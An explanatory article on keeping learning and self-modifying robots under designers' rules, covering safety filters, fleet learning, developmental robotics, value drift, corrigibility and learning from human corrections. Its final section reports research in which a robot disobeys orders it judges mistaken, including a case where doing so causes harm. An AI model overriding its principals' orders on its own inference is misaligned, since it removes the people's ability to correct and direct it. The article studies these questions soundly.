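# Can designers' rules keep control of robots that learn and modify themselves?

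## Rules, learning and self-modification in a robot

A learning robot's behaviour depends on its experience as well as on the program its engineers wrote. That experience may come from human demonstrations, from trial and error in a simulator, or from the robot's own work after a customer has switched it on. Engineers still state in advance what the robot must or must not do, and each such requirement is a *rule*. Learning complicates rules because the robot learns its behaviour from data instead of having it written by a person. Some robots also keep learning after delivery, so a rule that held on the first day may not hold a year later.

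A home robot might carry hot drinks from the kitchen to people elsewhere in the house, under the rule that it must not run into anyone. This example is hypothetical but plausible. The American company 1X has opened orders for NEO, a 168-centimetre humanoid, and SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes company videos in which it takes a mug from a person and carries it to the kitchen. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't yet manage a task longer than 30 seconds on its own. For harder chores, an employee steers it remotely, and 1X trains its model on those sessions. The company blocks cooking at first and promises that owners can mark rooms the robot may not enter. NEO therefore comes with rules, and 1X intends to extend its abilities through learning.

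### The parts of a learning robot

The drinks robot needs cameras, gauges that measure the angles of its joints, and perhaps touch sensors in its hands. It builds a *world model* from these sensors' readings. This is an internal description of its surroundings and its own body, which it uses to predict what its actions will do. The model includes where the table stands, how fast a child is crossing the hall and how a full mug will slosh when the robot turns. It is always incomplete. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain.

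The *policy* is the learned function that turns what the robot observes into actions. In many recent robots it is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. A *safety filter* is a component outside the policy that checks each proposed action and changes or blocks it if it would break a rule. Some robots also have a simple, verified *backup controller* that takes over when the learned policy cannot be trusted. The resulting action goes to the actuators, the motors that move the body.

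The remaining part is the *improvement procedure*, which proposes, tests and keeps changes to the robot but does not move anything itself. It may be a team of engineers with a training cluster, an automatic program, or a mixture of the two, and much of it may run far from the robot.

Real robots do not always have these parts as separate components, and many have no safety filter. Gao and colleagues note that one model can perform several of the functions, or that designers can spread them over learned and hand-built components. This matters for control because a designer has to know where a part begins and ends to protect it from change.

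### Two loops

A learning robot runs on two clocks. Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, a survey of robots that improve after delivery, describe the robot at stage $\tau$ of its life by five components:

$$s_\tau = (\pi_\tau, \Phi_\tau, \mathcal{M}_\tau, \mathcal{W}_\tau, \mathcal{B}_\tau)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\Phi$ the perception system, $\mathcal{M}$ the memory (including the learned world model), $\mathcal{W}$ the way the robot breaks tasks into steps, and $\mathcal{B}$ the software's description of the body, including its calibration and the condition of its sensors and motors.

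In the fast loop, which takes milliseconds to seconds, all five stay constant. The robot receives an observation $x_t$, takes the action $a_t = \pi_\tau(x_t)$, then observes the result and acts again. If a child steps into the hall, the drinks robot's estimate of the scene changes and it slows down. The robot has reacted without learning, so its policy would be the same if the child stepped out again tomorrow.

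In the slow loop, which takes hours to months, experience changes the robot itself:

$$s_{\tau+1} = \mathcal{E}(s_\tau, e_\tau, \theta_\tau)$$

The improvement procedure $\mathcal{E}$, with settings $\theta$, uses the experience $e_\tau$ to produce a changed robot. Nguyen and colleagues also allow for an even slower process that uses the same experience to change $\theta$. Each lasting change to the policy, world model, memory, code or rules is an *update*. The sequence of abilities and habits that the robot acquires over many updates is its *developmental trajectory*. This is the main subject of developmental robotics, which studies robots that build up skills in stages.

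The time spans are only typical. Nguyen and colleagues describe DayDreamer, a system whose physical four-legged robot learned to walk in about an hour and then adapted within ten minutes to being pushed. The loops differ in whether a change lasts. A lasting change does not have to alter the policy. If the drinks robot stores a note that the rug by the sofa slips, it has been updated even though the weights in its neural network are the same. New weights also need not reach the robot immediately. In the scheme that Gao and colleagues set out, developers validate candidate weights before releasing them, and activating them on a robot is a further step. Someone can refuse a change at each of these steps.

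### Four kinds of robot

The simplest kind of robot runs a fixed program. A welding arm in a car factory, for example, repeats the same movements through positions that an engineer entered. Engineers can inspect the whole program, and it changes only when one of them edits it.

Another kind of robot has a policy that developers train and then freeze. Nguyen and colleagues cite a full-size humanoid that learned to walk in simulation and, with no further training, climbed physical steps up to 30 centimetres high and slopes of up to 26.5 degrees. According to the survey, most humanoids in 2026 are of this kind. Even without updates, a robot with a frozen policy can perform worse in the home, or break a rule it used to follow, because joints wear, sensors drift and families buy furniture.

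Some physical robots also keep learning after deployment. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that share one policy and pool their experience. The starting policy came from human demonstrations and corrections. The robots then attempted tasks on their own, while operators marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the scene. The training program kept successful attempts in a shared store. For each failure, it took up to three seconds of observations from shortly before the end and searched the store for similar moments, possibly from another robot. It gave those moments extra weight in training, where the policy learned to copy the recorded actions. The robots then received the new version.

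The researchers tested the resulting policies 120 times per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. Success rates across five tasks reached 93.3 to 99.2 per cent, and the rate for packaging a phone rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) similarly uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial, error and reward) to improve a general-purpose policy from the experience of a deployed fleet. These are research systems with staff nearby, and their tasks are very different from household jobs such as carrying tea past a toddler. But they show that physical robots can keep learning, at scale, without an expert demonstrating every correction.

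A *self-modification* is an update that the system itself proposes and adopts. The fleet comes close, since software selects the examples and computes the new policy, but the selection procedure remains as its engineers built it.

A system of the fourth kind can change that procedure too. The clearest demonstration is a software agent with no body, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hyperagents*. One part of the program performs tasks, and another rewrites the program, including itself. In the robotics test, the program wrote reward functions, the formulas that score behaviour during training, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm used each one to train a simulated four-legged robot. The program practised on rewards for walking forward, and in the final test it had to write a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The median score on that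 test rose from 0.060 for the initial program to 0.372 after 100 rounds. It reached only 0.213 when the researchers kept the rewriting part fixed, so changes to the improvement procedure seem to account for much of the gain.

Even this system could not change its underlying language model, the tests that scored each new version or, in the main experiments, the method for choosing which versions to build on. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. As of 2026, a household robot that rewrites its own way of learning is still hypothetical, though people can reason about it and partly simulate it.

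### Where a rule can sit

Designers can put the no-collision rule into the training objective, the quantity that learning is meant to increase. The drinks robot might lose points in simulation whenever it comes too close to a person. Nguyen and colleagues describe a more elaborate version, CBF-RL, which uses a mathematical safety condition to limit exploration during training and to shape what the policy learns. A Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles without a separate filter at run time. Safe movement becomes part of the skill, but the rule then exists only as a tendency spread across the policy's weights, where no one can read it and further training may alter it.

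A large enough gain elsewhere can also outweigh the penalty for breaking a rule, and an objective that omits the rule doesn't protect it at all. The fleet in *Learning from Fleet Experience* learns to maximise the probability that an attempt succeeds. If its task had been serving drinks, a collision would have discouraged a behaviour only if the operators marked the attempt as a failure. Otherwise, a robot that brushed against someone while delivering a drink could have supplied an example for the other 95 robots to copy.

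Designers can instead put the rule in the instructions for a planner, the model that breaks a request such as "bring grandmother her tea" into steps. A list of such rules in ordinary language is called a *robot constitution*. People can read and edit it in minutes. Whether the robot follows it depends partly on how the planner interprets the words, since a rule such as "Do not run into people" specifies no distance or speed. It also depends on whether the policy underneath carries out the plan as intended.

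A safety filter keeps the rule separate from the learned policy. Designers might translate the rule into a minimum distance from any detected person, which shrinks as the robot slows down, and have the filter check every movement against that distance. Retraining the policy doesn't change the filter's code, provided the improvement procedure has no permission to write to it. But the filter depends on the sensors and the world model, so if they miss the child behind the armchair, it will allow a movement that hits the child.

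The last place is in the slow loop, in the conditions for accepting updates. An *acceptance test* is a check that an update must pass before it is kept. For the drinks robot, every candidate policy might have to cross a simulated living room thousands of times without touching anyone. Nguyen and colleagues give this idea a mathematical form. In compact notation, a robot that improves over its lifetime should maximise

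$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_\tau \gamma^\tau \left(U_\tau - a D_\tau - b R_\tau\right)\right] \quad \text{subject to } s_\tau \in \mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}} \text{ for every } \tau$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, $U_\tau$ is the total usefulness of the robot's work during stage $\tau$, $D_\tau$ is the cost of changing faster than anyone can verify, and $R_\tau$ is the cost of losing old abilities. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much these costs count, and $\gamma$ how much later stages count. The terms inside the brackets trade off against one another. The condition at the end does not: no amount of usefulness buys a way out of the safe set $\mathcal{S}_{\text{safe}}$. The hard part is to find out whether a particular robot is in that set. An acceptance test supplies evidence about it, and evidence from a simulator is only as good as the simulator.

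### Three questions about control

"Keeping control" of such a robot covers three separate things, and a robot can pass on one and fail on another.

*Do the robot's actions obey the rule?* This question concerns the fast loop. The drinks robot has to keep clear of people today, with its present policy, in the rooms where it works. Testing the robot with its policy frozen can address this question, but only for the conditions tested.

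A designer's rule may erode as a robot updates itself. Suppose the improvement procedure rewards quick deliveries, and each new policy passes a little closer to people's chairs than the last. No single change looks alarming, but after fifty of them the robot carries boiling water right past people's knees. This would be *value drift*, a gradual, unplanned change in what a system in effect pursues or respects. Nguyen and colleagues propose a check against one form of this drift, which forbids any update that makes the robot worse on a protected list of safety-critical measures, however much it gains elsewhere. To their knowledge, no existing humanoid system enforces such a check.

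*Can people still stop and correct the robot?* Stopping a robot safely is partly an engineering problem. A humanoid that loses power in mid-stride may fall, and one that halts abruptly may spill its tea on the person it was avoiding, so a backup controller might have to bring both the body and the mug to rest. Correction takes longer because people need to pause learning, restore an earlier version and keep the robot from relearning the fault. In a fleet, the fix must also reach every machine, and the robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* may run different versions of the shared policy at the same time. *Corrigibility* means accepting being stopped, corrected or changed by the people responsible, without resisting or manipulating them. A welding arm needs little more than a working stop button to be corrigible, but corrigibility is harder to secure in a system that can plan around an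 interruption or edit the code that responds to one.

Lawmakers make much the same division. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers the safety of machinery, sets requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Their control systems must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space. Manufacturers must prevent potentially hazardous changes to settings or rules, including changes the machine generates while learning. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times, and nothing may impede stopping it. The regulation doesn't specify how an engineer could show that a neural network meets these requirements. It also excludes household appliances for domestic use to the extent that EU directives on low-voltage or radio equipment cover them, so it may not apply to the robot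 with the hot drinks.

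## How rules and experience shape a robot's development

A learning robot produces much of its own training data. Its present abilities determine what it tries, which determines what it observes and therefore what it can do after the next update. In the equation for the slow loop, the experience $e_\tau$ comes from running the current policy $\pi_\tau$. An early difference between two robots can therefore last or grow, even if designers gave both the same rules and learning procedure. This is *path dependence*, meaning that a robot's later habits depend on the order of its experiences as well as on its starting point.

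### How identical robots come to differ

Suppose two families buy identical drinks robots, both with the no-collision rule. Each kitchen has two doors to the living room, one leading past the grandmother's armchair and the other past the dining table. Both routes are equally quick and reliable. The improvement procedure trains each robot to copy its successful deliveries, so the probability of choosing a door equals that door's share of past successes. Both robots start with one recorded success per door, so they are equally likely to choose either door first. A robot that happens to pass the armchair now has two of its three successes on that route, so it goes that way next time with probability 2/3. If it does, the probability rises to 3/4, and another armchair delivery raises it to 4/5.

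Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. After ten deliveries, the probability that all ten trips went past the armchair is 1/11, the same as the probability of five trips each way. Over many deliveries, each robot's share settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. About one robot in five ends up using the same door for more than 90 per cent of its trips, a habit that breaks no rule and that nobody chose.

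Real learning procedures are more complicated. If the armchair route failed more often, the robot would normally come to favour the other door, but only if it still tried that door often enough to gather evidence. Designers also decide how much a rare success counts. The method in *Learning While Deploying* estimates a spread of possible outcomes for each action, because a single average could hide an unusual movement that works rarely but repeatably.

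Robots that share a policy don't grow different from one another in this way, though the fleet as a whole could still have developed differently. The training program in *Learning from Fleet Experience* keeps only recent successes in the shared store, so a method that the robots stop using eventually disappears from it, even if it was a good one.

### Designing the learning instead of the behaviour

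Researchers in developmental robotics studied this process long before companies trained robot fleets. Lungarella and Gómez (2009), in *Developmental Robotics*, trace the idea back to Alan Turing in 1950. They describe designers who start and maintain a developmental process instead of programming a robot for a specific task. The robot acquires its abilities by interacting with objects and people. They advise designers against building in a control structure based on their own understanding of the robot's physics, because a robot that learns those physics for itself tends to cope better with change.

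Designers still have to build in some abilities for a robot to develop at all, but if they build in every ability, it has nothing left to develop. Lungarella and Gómez recommend starting with limited senses and movements, as infants do, adding complexity gradually, and using an internal measure of value to guide exploration. They offer these as candidate principles and acknowledge that the field had no general theory of development.

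### A reward for learning progress

A robot without an assigned task still needs a way to choose its next action. One option is to reward it for actions whose results its world model predicts badly, since those seem to offer the most to learn. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) explain in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that this can go wrong because some events stay unpredictable however often the robot observes them. A robot with this reward might repeatedly run into a wall at speed because it cannot predict how it will bounce.

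Oudeyer and his co-authors reward the fall in prediction error instead:

$$L(t) = \bar{e}(t-k) - \bar{e}(t)$$

Here $\bar{e}(t)$ is the average squared prediction error over recent attempts at one kind of activity, and $\bar{e}(t-k)$ is the same average $k$ attempts earlier. Typically, $k$ is 15 and the averages use a smoothing setting of 25. The program sorts the robot's experiences into regions of similar situations, each with its own predictor and error record. Otherwise, a switch from a hard activity to an easy one would look like progress. The robot usually picks the action with the highest expected progress, but it typically makes 35 per cent of its choices at random.

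The table below uses invented numbers for a robot with three activities. Each cell gives the earlier average error, the recent average error and the difference between them, which is the reward.

| Step | Turning the head | Biting a toy | Watching people pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 − 0.30 = **0.20** | 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05 | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 | head |
| 2 | 0.30 − 0.15 = **0.15** | 0.75 − 0.67 = 0.08 | 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01 | head |
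| 3 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.67 − 0.57 = **0.10** | 0.91 − 0.90 = 0.01 | bite |
| 4 | 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.00 | 0.57 − 0.35 = **0.22** | 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.00 | bite |

The robot practises head movements until it can predict their results, then moves on to biting, where its occasional random attempts have begun to bring rewards. It never settles on watching people. That activity has the largest prediction error at every step, so a reward for error alone would have kept the robot there.

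The table also shows how chance can affect which activity the robot tries first. If a few lucky bites before step 1 had lowered the recent biting error to 0.55, biting would have scored 0.25, and the robot would have started by gathering data on biting.

Oudeyer and his co-authors first tested the method on a simulated two-wheeled robot that could make sounds. Some sounds made a toy move at random, some made it jump to the robot, and others made it stand still, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot concentrated first on the easy case, in which the toy jumped to it, and then on the harder case, in which the toy stood still. It rarely made the sounds that moved the toy at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder case about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

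### The Playground Experiment

In the Playground Experiment, the researchers put a physical robot, a four-legged Sony AIBO robot dog, on a baby's play mat among toys that it could bite, bash with a leg or only look at. It could turn its head, bash, and crouch to bite, but it could not walk. Its sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It started without the information that biting works only when a bitable object is in front of its mouth.

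Oudeyer and colleagues describe one run in detail. The robot began with random actions, then spent a period just looking around. Next it bit and bashed in all directions without aiming at a particular toy, and then it concentrated on looking around one of the objects. After that, it began to regularly bite the bitable toy and, later, hit the bashable one. The researchers had not programmed this order or set either skill as a goal.

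Further runs with the physical robot differed in their details. Each took hours, so the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a simulator on them and used it to run the experiment 200 times. Only 34 per cent of these runs showed the full sequence of looking around, then unsuccessful biting and bashing, then successful biting and bashing. Every run included a period of regular successful biting, but only 78 per cent included one of regular successful bashing. In rare runs the robot concentrated on bashing before biting, and in one illustrated in the paper, it mastered bashing before it had focused on anything else.

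The learning program and the simulated mat were the same each time, so the differences presumably came from random choices. The designers' formula made some developments very likely, and biting usually came before bashing because it has fewer settings to learn. Even so, about one simulated robot in five never learned a skill that the others did. The toys and movements were very simple, and a household robot has far more opportunities for its development to vary.

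### Restrictions that lift in stages

Designers can influence a robot's development more by restricting what it can do at first. Law, Shaw and colleagues (2014), in *A psychology based approach for longitudinal development in cognitive robotics*, did this with an iCub, a humanoid research robot. They used 15 of its 53 joint movements and modelled its progress on an infant's first months. New events attracted the robot's attention, and it gradually paid less attention to repeated ones. The program held back most of the joints and released them based on how well the robot had mastered earlier skills, rather than at set times.

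| Joints held back | What released them | What followed on the physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | Start of the experiment | Eye movements towards targets, from the start |
| Neck | Sufficient control of the eyes | Eyes and head turning together, from 20 minutes |
| Shoulders and elbows | Sufficient control of gaze, while the torso was not learning | Guided reaching, from 60 minutes |
| Torso | Sufficient control of gaze, while the arms were not learning | Bending at the waist to reach, from 120 minutes |

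The robot became able to grasp deliberately when its shoulders were released. Before then, its hand closed only by reflex when something touched it. The robot was exploring objects by 170 minutes and stacking them by 210, and the experiment ended at 230. The early stages of reaching took place in simulation because uncontrolled arm movements could have caused damage. The researchers also restricted the simulated robot's senses. It first learned arm movements by touch and joint position alone, then with coarse vision, then with fine vision. It could use vision to correct a movement under way only after it had made successful reaches.

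The timing of a release affected the robot's learning. Law and colleagues ran seven one-hour sessions in which they freed the robot's neck at different times. When they freed it immediately, the robot could not learn correct head movements until its eye control had partly developed, and learning was slower overall. It learned most about head movements when they waited 10 to 20 minutes. A longer wait left too little time for practice.

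The robot's surroundings also limited what it learned, even though no one had written a rule to do so. With a single stationary target, the robot learned eye movements for only about half of its visual field. Coverage rose to around 80 per cent once the head could move and the target appeared in new positions.

Earlier experience also directly shaped later skill. In one comparison, the robot's hand travelled 7.5 per cent further than the straight-line distance to its target when it could build on arm positions from its earlier stages, and 49.5 per cent further when it could not. Stages also kept the robot's memory manageable. In simulation, learning to touch or point at objects produced 227 stored records of what an action does in a given situation, compared with 19,244 without stages.

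Law and colleagues nevertheless report that the robot developed differently from one experiment to the next, particularly in the later stages. The restrictions gave its development a general order, while its early skills and surroundings affected what it did within that order.

### Improving at real tasks

The same loop now operates on much more capable robots. The company Physical Intelligence trained a vision-language-action model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report in $\pi^*_{0.6}$ how it improved through practice. They tested it on physical robots, each with two arms and three cameras, that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes.

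In a web article of the same name, Physical Intelligence (2025) explains why demonstrations were not enough. A policy that imitates people makes small errors, such as gripping an object in slightly the wrong place. The robot is then in a situation slightly unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make a larger error, so the errors compound. The robot's own attempts provide data about the situations its mistakes create.

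After each attempt, a person labelled it a success or a failure. In some attempts an expert also took over by remote control to correct mistakes, one of several ways in which robots learn from people. The training reward was

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $C$ is a large penalty. A second neural network learned to predict this reward over the rest of the attempt. The program used its predictions to score each action, then labelled the action positive or negative. Expert corrections always counted as positive. The policy learned from good and bad actions alike, together with their labels, and in operation the program asked it for positive ones.

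On espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Final success rates exceeded 90 per cent on every task except varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised output by 50 per cent without any expert corrections. Box assembly needed 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Its output fell after the first round but reached about twice its original level after the second. The company made these measurements itself, but it also ran the system outside short trials, including making espresso continuously for 13 hours.

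Amin and colleagues state that the system is not fully autonomous, since people label attempts, intervene and reset the scene. They also describe its exploration as largely greedy, meaning that the robot mostly repeats actions its policy already makes likely, and new solutions come from random variation or human intervention. The same mechanism gave the two drinks robots their different routes.

To avoid drift, the researchers started each round of training from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version. This discards the weights from earlier rounds but keeps the robot's recorded attempts, which still influence its next policy. It does not establish whether the robot will keep following rules after many such rounds.

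### What a starting rule settles

Designers have the firmest control over a robot's limits. The AIBO could not leave its mat because it had no walking movement to select, even if walking would have offered more learning progress. But nothing in the learning-progress formula would have stopped it from biting a finger. Limits also affect what a robot learns, because when a safety filter blocks a movement during practice, the robot gets no data on that movement's results.

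Starting rules can also influence the order and speed of a robot's development. A manufacturer might let the drinks robot carry only cold water until it has made 500 deliveries without a spill, and then allow hot tea. The robot would practise on harmless loads first, as the iCub practised with its eyes before its arms. But this test measures only spills, so a robot that has learned to brush past people's chairs while carrying cold water can pass it, and will keep the habit when it starts to carry tea.

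Those boundaries still leave a robot many choices, including how to combine permitted actions. After learning to hold and move objects, the iCub tried its button-pressing action with an object still in its hand. Nobody had programmed that combination, and Law and colleagues welcomed it as a possible route to tool use. Similarly, a drinks robot that is allowed to carry mugs and push doors open could push a door with the hand holding the mug.

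Designers can sometimes correct a habit after it appears. Amin and colleagues' robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. They began counting an attempt as a success only if the collar faced up, and after two rounds of 600 attempts the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time, with no new demonstrations or corrections. This worked because the researchers already knew about the fault and could recognise it in every attempt. Designers would need to do the same to correct a robot's habit of passing too close to an armchair.

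## What robots learn from the people around them

A home robot learns from its owner, relatives and visitors rather than from its designers. They show the robot a movement, push its arm aside, press a thumbs-down button or tell it to keep away from the baby. The robot has only a record of what they did and must use it to infer what they wanted. It may mistake a person's error for a preference, which can weaken a designer's rule without anyone editing it.

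### Demonstrations

A person demonstrates a task by moving the robot's arm by hand or by steering the robot with a controller. The robot records its positions, the state of its gripper and its camera images. A policy trained on these records learns which action usually follows each observation. The training treats every recorded movement as intended, so the policy's typical error is to copy a clumsy one.

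Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, measured how well inexperienced people teach robots. Eight people taught a physical Franka robot arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a measuring point with a probe and wrap a cable around a fixture. Five of them had never guided a robot arm by hand, and seven had never steered one with gestures. The participants recorded 168 demonstrations, and the researchers replayed each one at least three times unless it looked unsafe. The table gives the percentage of replays that succeeded.

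| Task | Guiding the arm by hand | Game controller | Hand gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg | 88.0 | 99.2 | 92.7 |
| Probe | 83.0 | 80.3 | 72.2 |
| Cable | 58.1 | 53.1 | 48.8 |

Most failures came from slipped grasps, poor alignment or missing final steps, and few from misunderstanding the task. The researchers judged about 4 per cent of the demonstrations unsafe because replaying them could have damaged the robot or the equipment. They replayed each recording under its original conditions, so the figures measure the teaching but not how well a policy would generalise from it.

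Experienced operators fail too. In the dataset behind *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (2019), about 15 per cent of human demonstrations did not accomplish the task. Engineers can discard those, but it is harder to spot a demonstration that completes the task while breaking a rule.

People teach a robot better once they see how it has interpreted the lesson. Ugur, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Staged Development of Robot Skills*, asked three people to teach a physical robot to move one object to the far side of another without disturbing it. The robot divided each demonstration into steps wherever the teacher paused for a second, but the researchers didn't tell the teachers this. The teachers began with quick movements and no pauses, and the robot failed. They needed 14, 20 and 18 attempts, and began to teach suitably only after the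 9th, 14th and 13th. By then they were moving more slowly and in straighter lines, with pauses between movements. All three had engineering backgrounds, so other people might take longer.

Training can shorten this process. *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) reports that guidance improved novices' demonstrations, even on tasks they had not practised. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a planned study of the same question in a realistic home, where people without robotics experience will choose household tasks and teach them to a robot over three visits.

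### Corrections

A person can correct a robot while it is moving by pushing its arm or taking over the controls, and the robot records the difference between its own movement and the corrected one. According to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), robots that learn from physical corrections usually use them to estimate a reward function instead of changing the policy directly. They infer which features of the movement the person cares about, such as the arm's height above the table or the angle of a cup it is holding.

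The typical error is to credit the wrong feature. In an example from *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person pushes the arm closer to the table and accidentally tilts the coffee. The robot compares the features $\Phi$ of the two movements:

$$\Delta\Phi = \Phi(\xi_{\text{corrected}}) - \Phi(\xi_{\text{robot}})$$

If the robot adjusts its estimate for every feature that changed, it also learns that the person likes tilted cups. In the paper's method, the robot assumes that each push was meant to change one feature, works out which, and updates only that one, but a person who meant to change two things has to push twice.

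When someone takes over by remote control, the robot can also learn to copy what they do. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies Amin and colleagues' training method to humanoid robots in shops, and likewise labels every human intervention as good, regardless of the value network's estimate. These labels are only as reliable as the human's skill. In *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026), a person steering a robot through a delicate insertion succeeded about 40 per cent of the time at the default control setting. Scaling hand movements down to smaller robot movements made the robot's approach more precise.

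### When a stop looks like a success

Suppose the drinks robot approaches the grandmother's armchair too fast. Her grandson hits the emergency stop, takes the mug from the robot and gives it to her. Because the tea has arrived, he marks the delivery as a success, even though the robot rushed at the armchair and froze. A policy that copies successful attempts will learn to do both. If the software also records the stop as an intervention and labels all interventions as good, the robot will be trained even more strongly to stop abruptly beside people while holding hot tea.

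In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) advise keeping emergency stops distinct from demonstrations of success. They also warn that if the records omit interventions, a policy can appear safe on its own when a person rescued it. They present these as requirements, not as findings from an accident, but the mistake follows directly from how such labels work.

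Engineers can avoid this by splitting the record at the stop. The seconds before it are evidence of a bad approach. The button caused the halt, so the policy should not imitate it, and the grandson did the handover. *RaC* (2025) already ends every attempt once an intervention is over, because anything the robot does afterwards starts from a situation that a person helped to create and may teach little about the situations the robot will reach alone. The same cut would also prevent the grandson's handover from making a dangerous approach count as a success.

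### Approval and spoken preferences

Approval and disapproval are easier to give than a demonstration. A person marks an attempt as good or bad, or chooses the better of two. *PARAssist* (2026) cites earlier work in which a system learned someone's preferred driving style from choices between pairs of trajectories. The robot may receive only one label for a minute of movement, and must infer which part the label refers to. Its typical error is crediting or blaming the wrong part. If the grandmother presses thumbs-down because her tea is cold, the robot may learn to avoid a good route.

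Spoken or typed preferences carry more information. The robot records the words and the scene and infers a preference that should also apply on other occasions, but it typically gets the scope wrong. "Not so close to the baby" could refer to this baby, any sleeping baby, or all small children. *PARAssist* describes some systems that use a language model to turn a few written examples into general sorting rules, and another that asks the user clarifying questions.

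In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), participants watched a robot move and typed what was wrong with the movement, and the robot's learned reward changed after each correction. The researchers later combined typed corrections with expert demonstrations on a physical Franka arm, and the system had learned the intended reward by the end of the sequence. But they had told participants which preference to teach, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. Someone at home may be less sure what they want, or may change their mind.

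### Weighing a preference against a mistake

A robot can allow for human error by asking how well different explanations fit what a person did. Suppose a father twice steers the drinks robot closer to his child. Perhaps he prefers it to pass closer, or perhaps he is happy with the usual distance and was careless. The robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the preference and 0.8 for carelessness. It assumes that a father who wanted it closer would steer it that way on 70 per cent of trips, and a careless one on 20 per cent. Bayes' rule then gives

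$$P(\text{closer preferred} \mid \text{two corrections}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7^2}{0.2 \times 0.7^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.098}{0.130} \approx 0.75$$

One correction would have raised the probability only to 0.47. The second makes the preference three times as likely as carelessness.

This calculation treats the two corrections as independent, as did the earlier online methods that *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) reviews. But the corrections are not independent if the father was on the phone both times. If a careless father who has steered the robot closer once has a 90 per cent chance of doing it again, the weight for carelessness becomes $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.144$, and the probability of a real preference falls to 0.40.

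The father may also have had a reason the robot has not considered, such as avoiding a slippery rug. If that explanation starts with a probability of 0.2, the other two scale down to 0.16 and 0.64. Suppose also that a father avoiding the rug would steer closer to the child on 90 per cent of trips. If his corrections are independent, the rug explanation now has a probability of 0.61 and the preference only 0.29. A robot whose world model doesn't include the rug cannot reach this answer.

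*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) addresses this problem by estimating how well a correction fits any feature the robot can represent. Each participant physically corrected a robot once as it moved, and the researchers later analysed the recordings, varying which features the robot could use. When the relevant feature was missing, a method that learned equally from every correction substantially changed its estimates of unrelated features. When a correction fits poorly, the robot should learn little from it or ask for clarification.

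Even if the robot infers the father's preference correctly, that does not make it safe to pass closer to the child. If designers have put a minimum distance in a safety filter, his preference can change the route only within that limit. If the robot instead learns that minimum from corrections, two absent-minded pushes may change it.

### When inferring preferences beats obeying orders

An order can be mistaken too. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then acts on that estimate. The robot and the person share the same goals, but only the person knows how much each feature of an outcome matters. These weights are $\theta$. The person usually gives good orders but sometimes errs:

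$$P(\text{order } o) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q(s, o; \theta)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the value of carrying out order $o$ in situation $s$. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the person almost always gives the best order, and when it is very large, the orders are nearly random. Milli and colleagues define the advantage of autonomy as the expected extra reward from the robot's own choice:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{order})\right]$$

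An obedient robot always has $\Delta = 0$. Milli and colleagues prove that $\Delta$ is never negative in any round for a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of all past orders. Such a robot gains an advantage whenever the person is imperfect, because it can learn more about the person's wishes from many orders together than from the latest one alone. To gain this advantage, it must sometimes disobey. In the long run it follows only the orders that are actually best. The more errors the person makes, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the longer it takes to learn.

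The proof assumes that the robot can represent everything the person cares about. Suppose the father sends the drinks robot the long way round because the baby is asleep beside the armchair, but the robot evaluates routes only by time and spills. The order then looks like a mistake, so the robot takes the short route and wakes the baby. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that obeyed every order. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than robots that obeyed every order. A wrong estimate of $\beta$ had no effect on robots that adopt whichever weights make past orders most probable.

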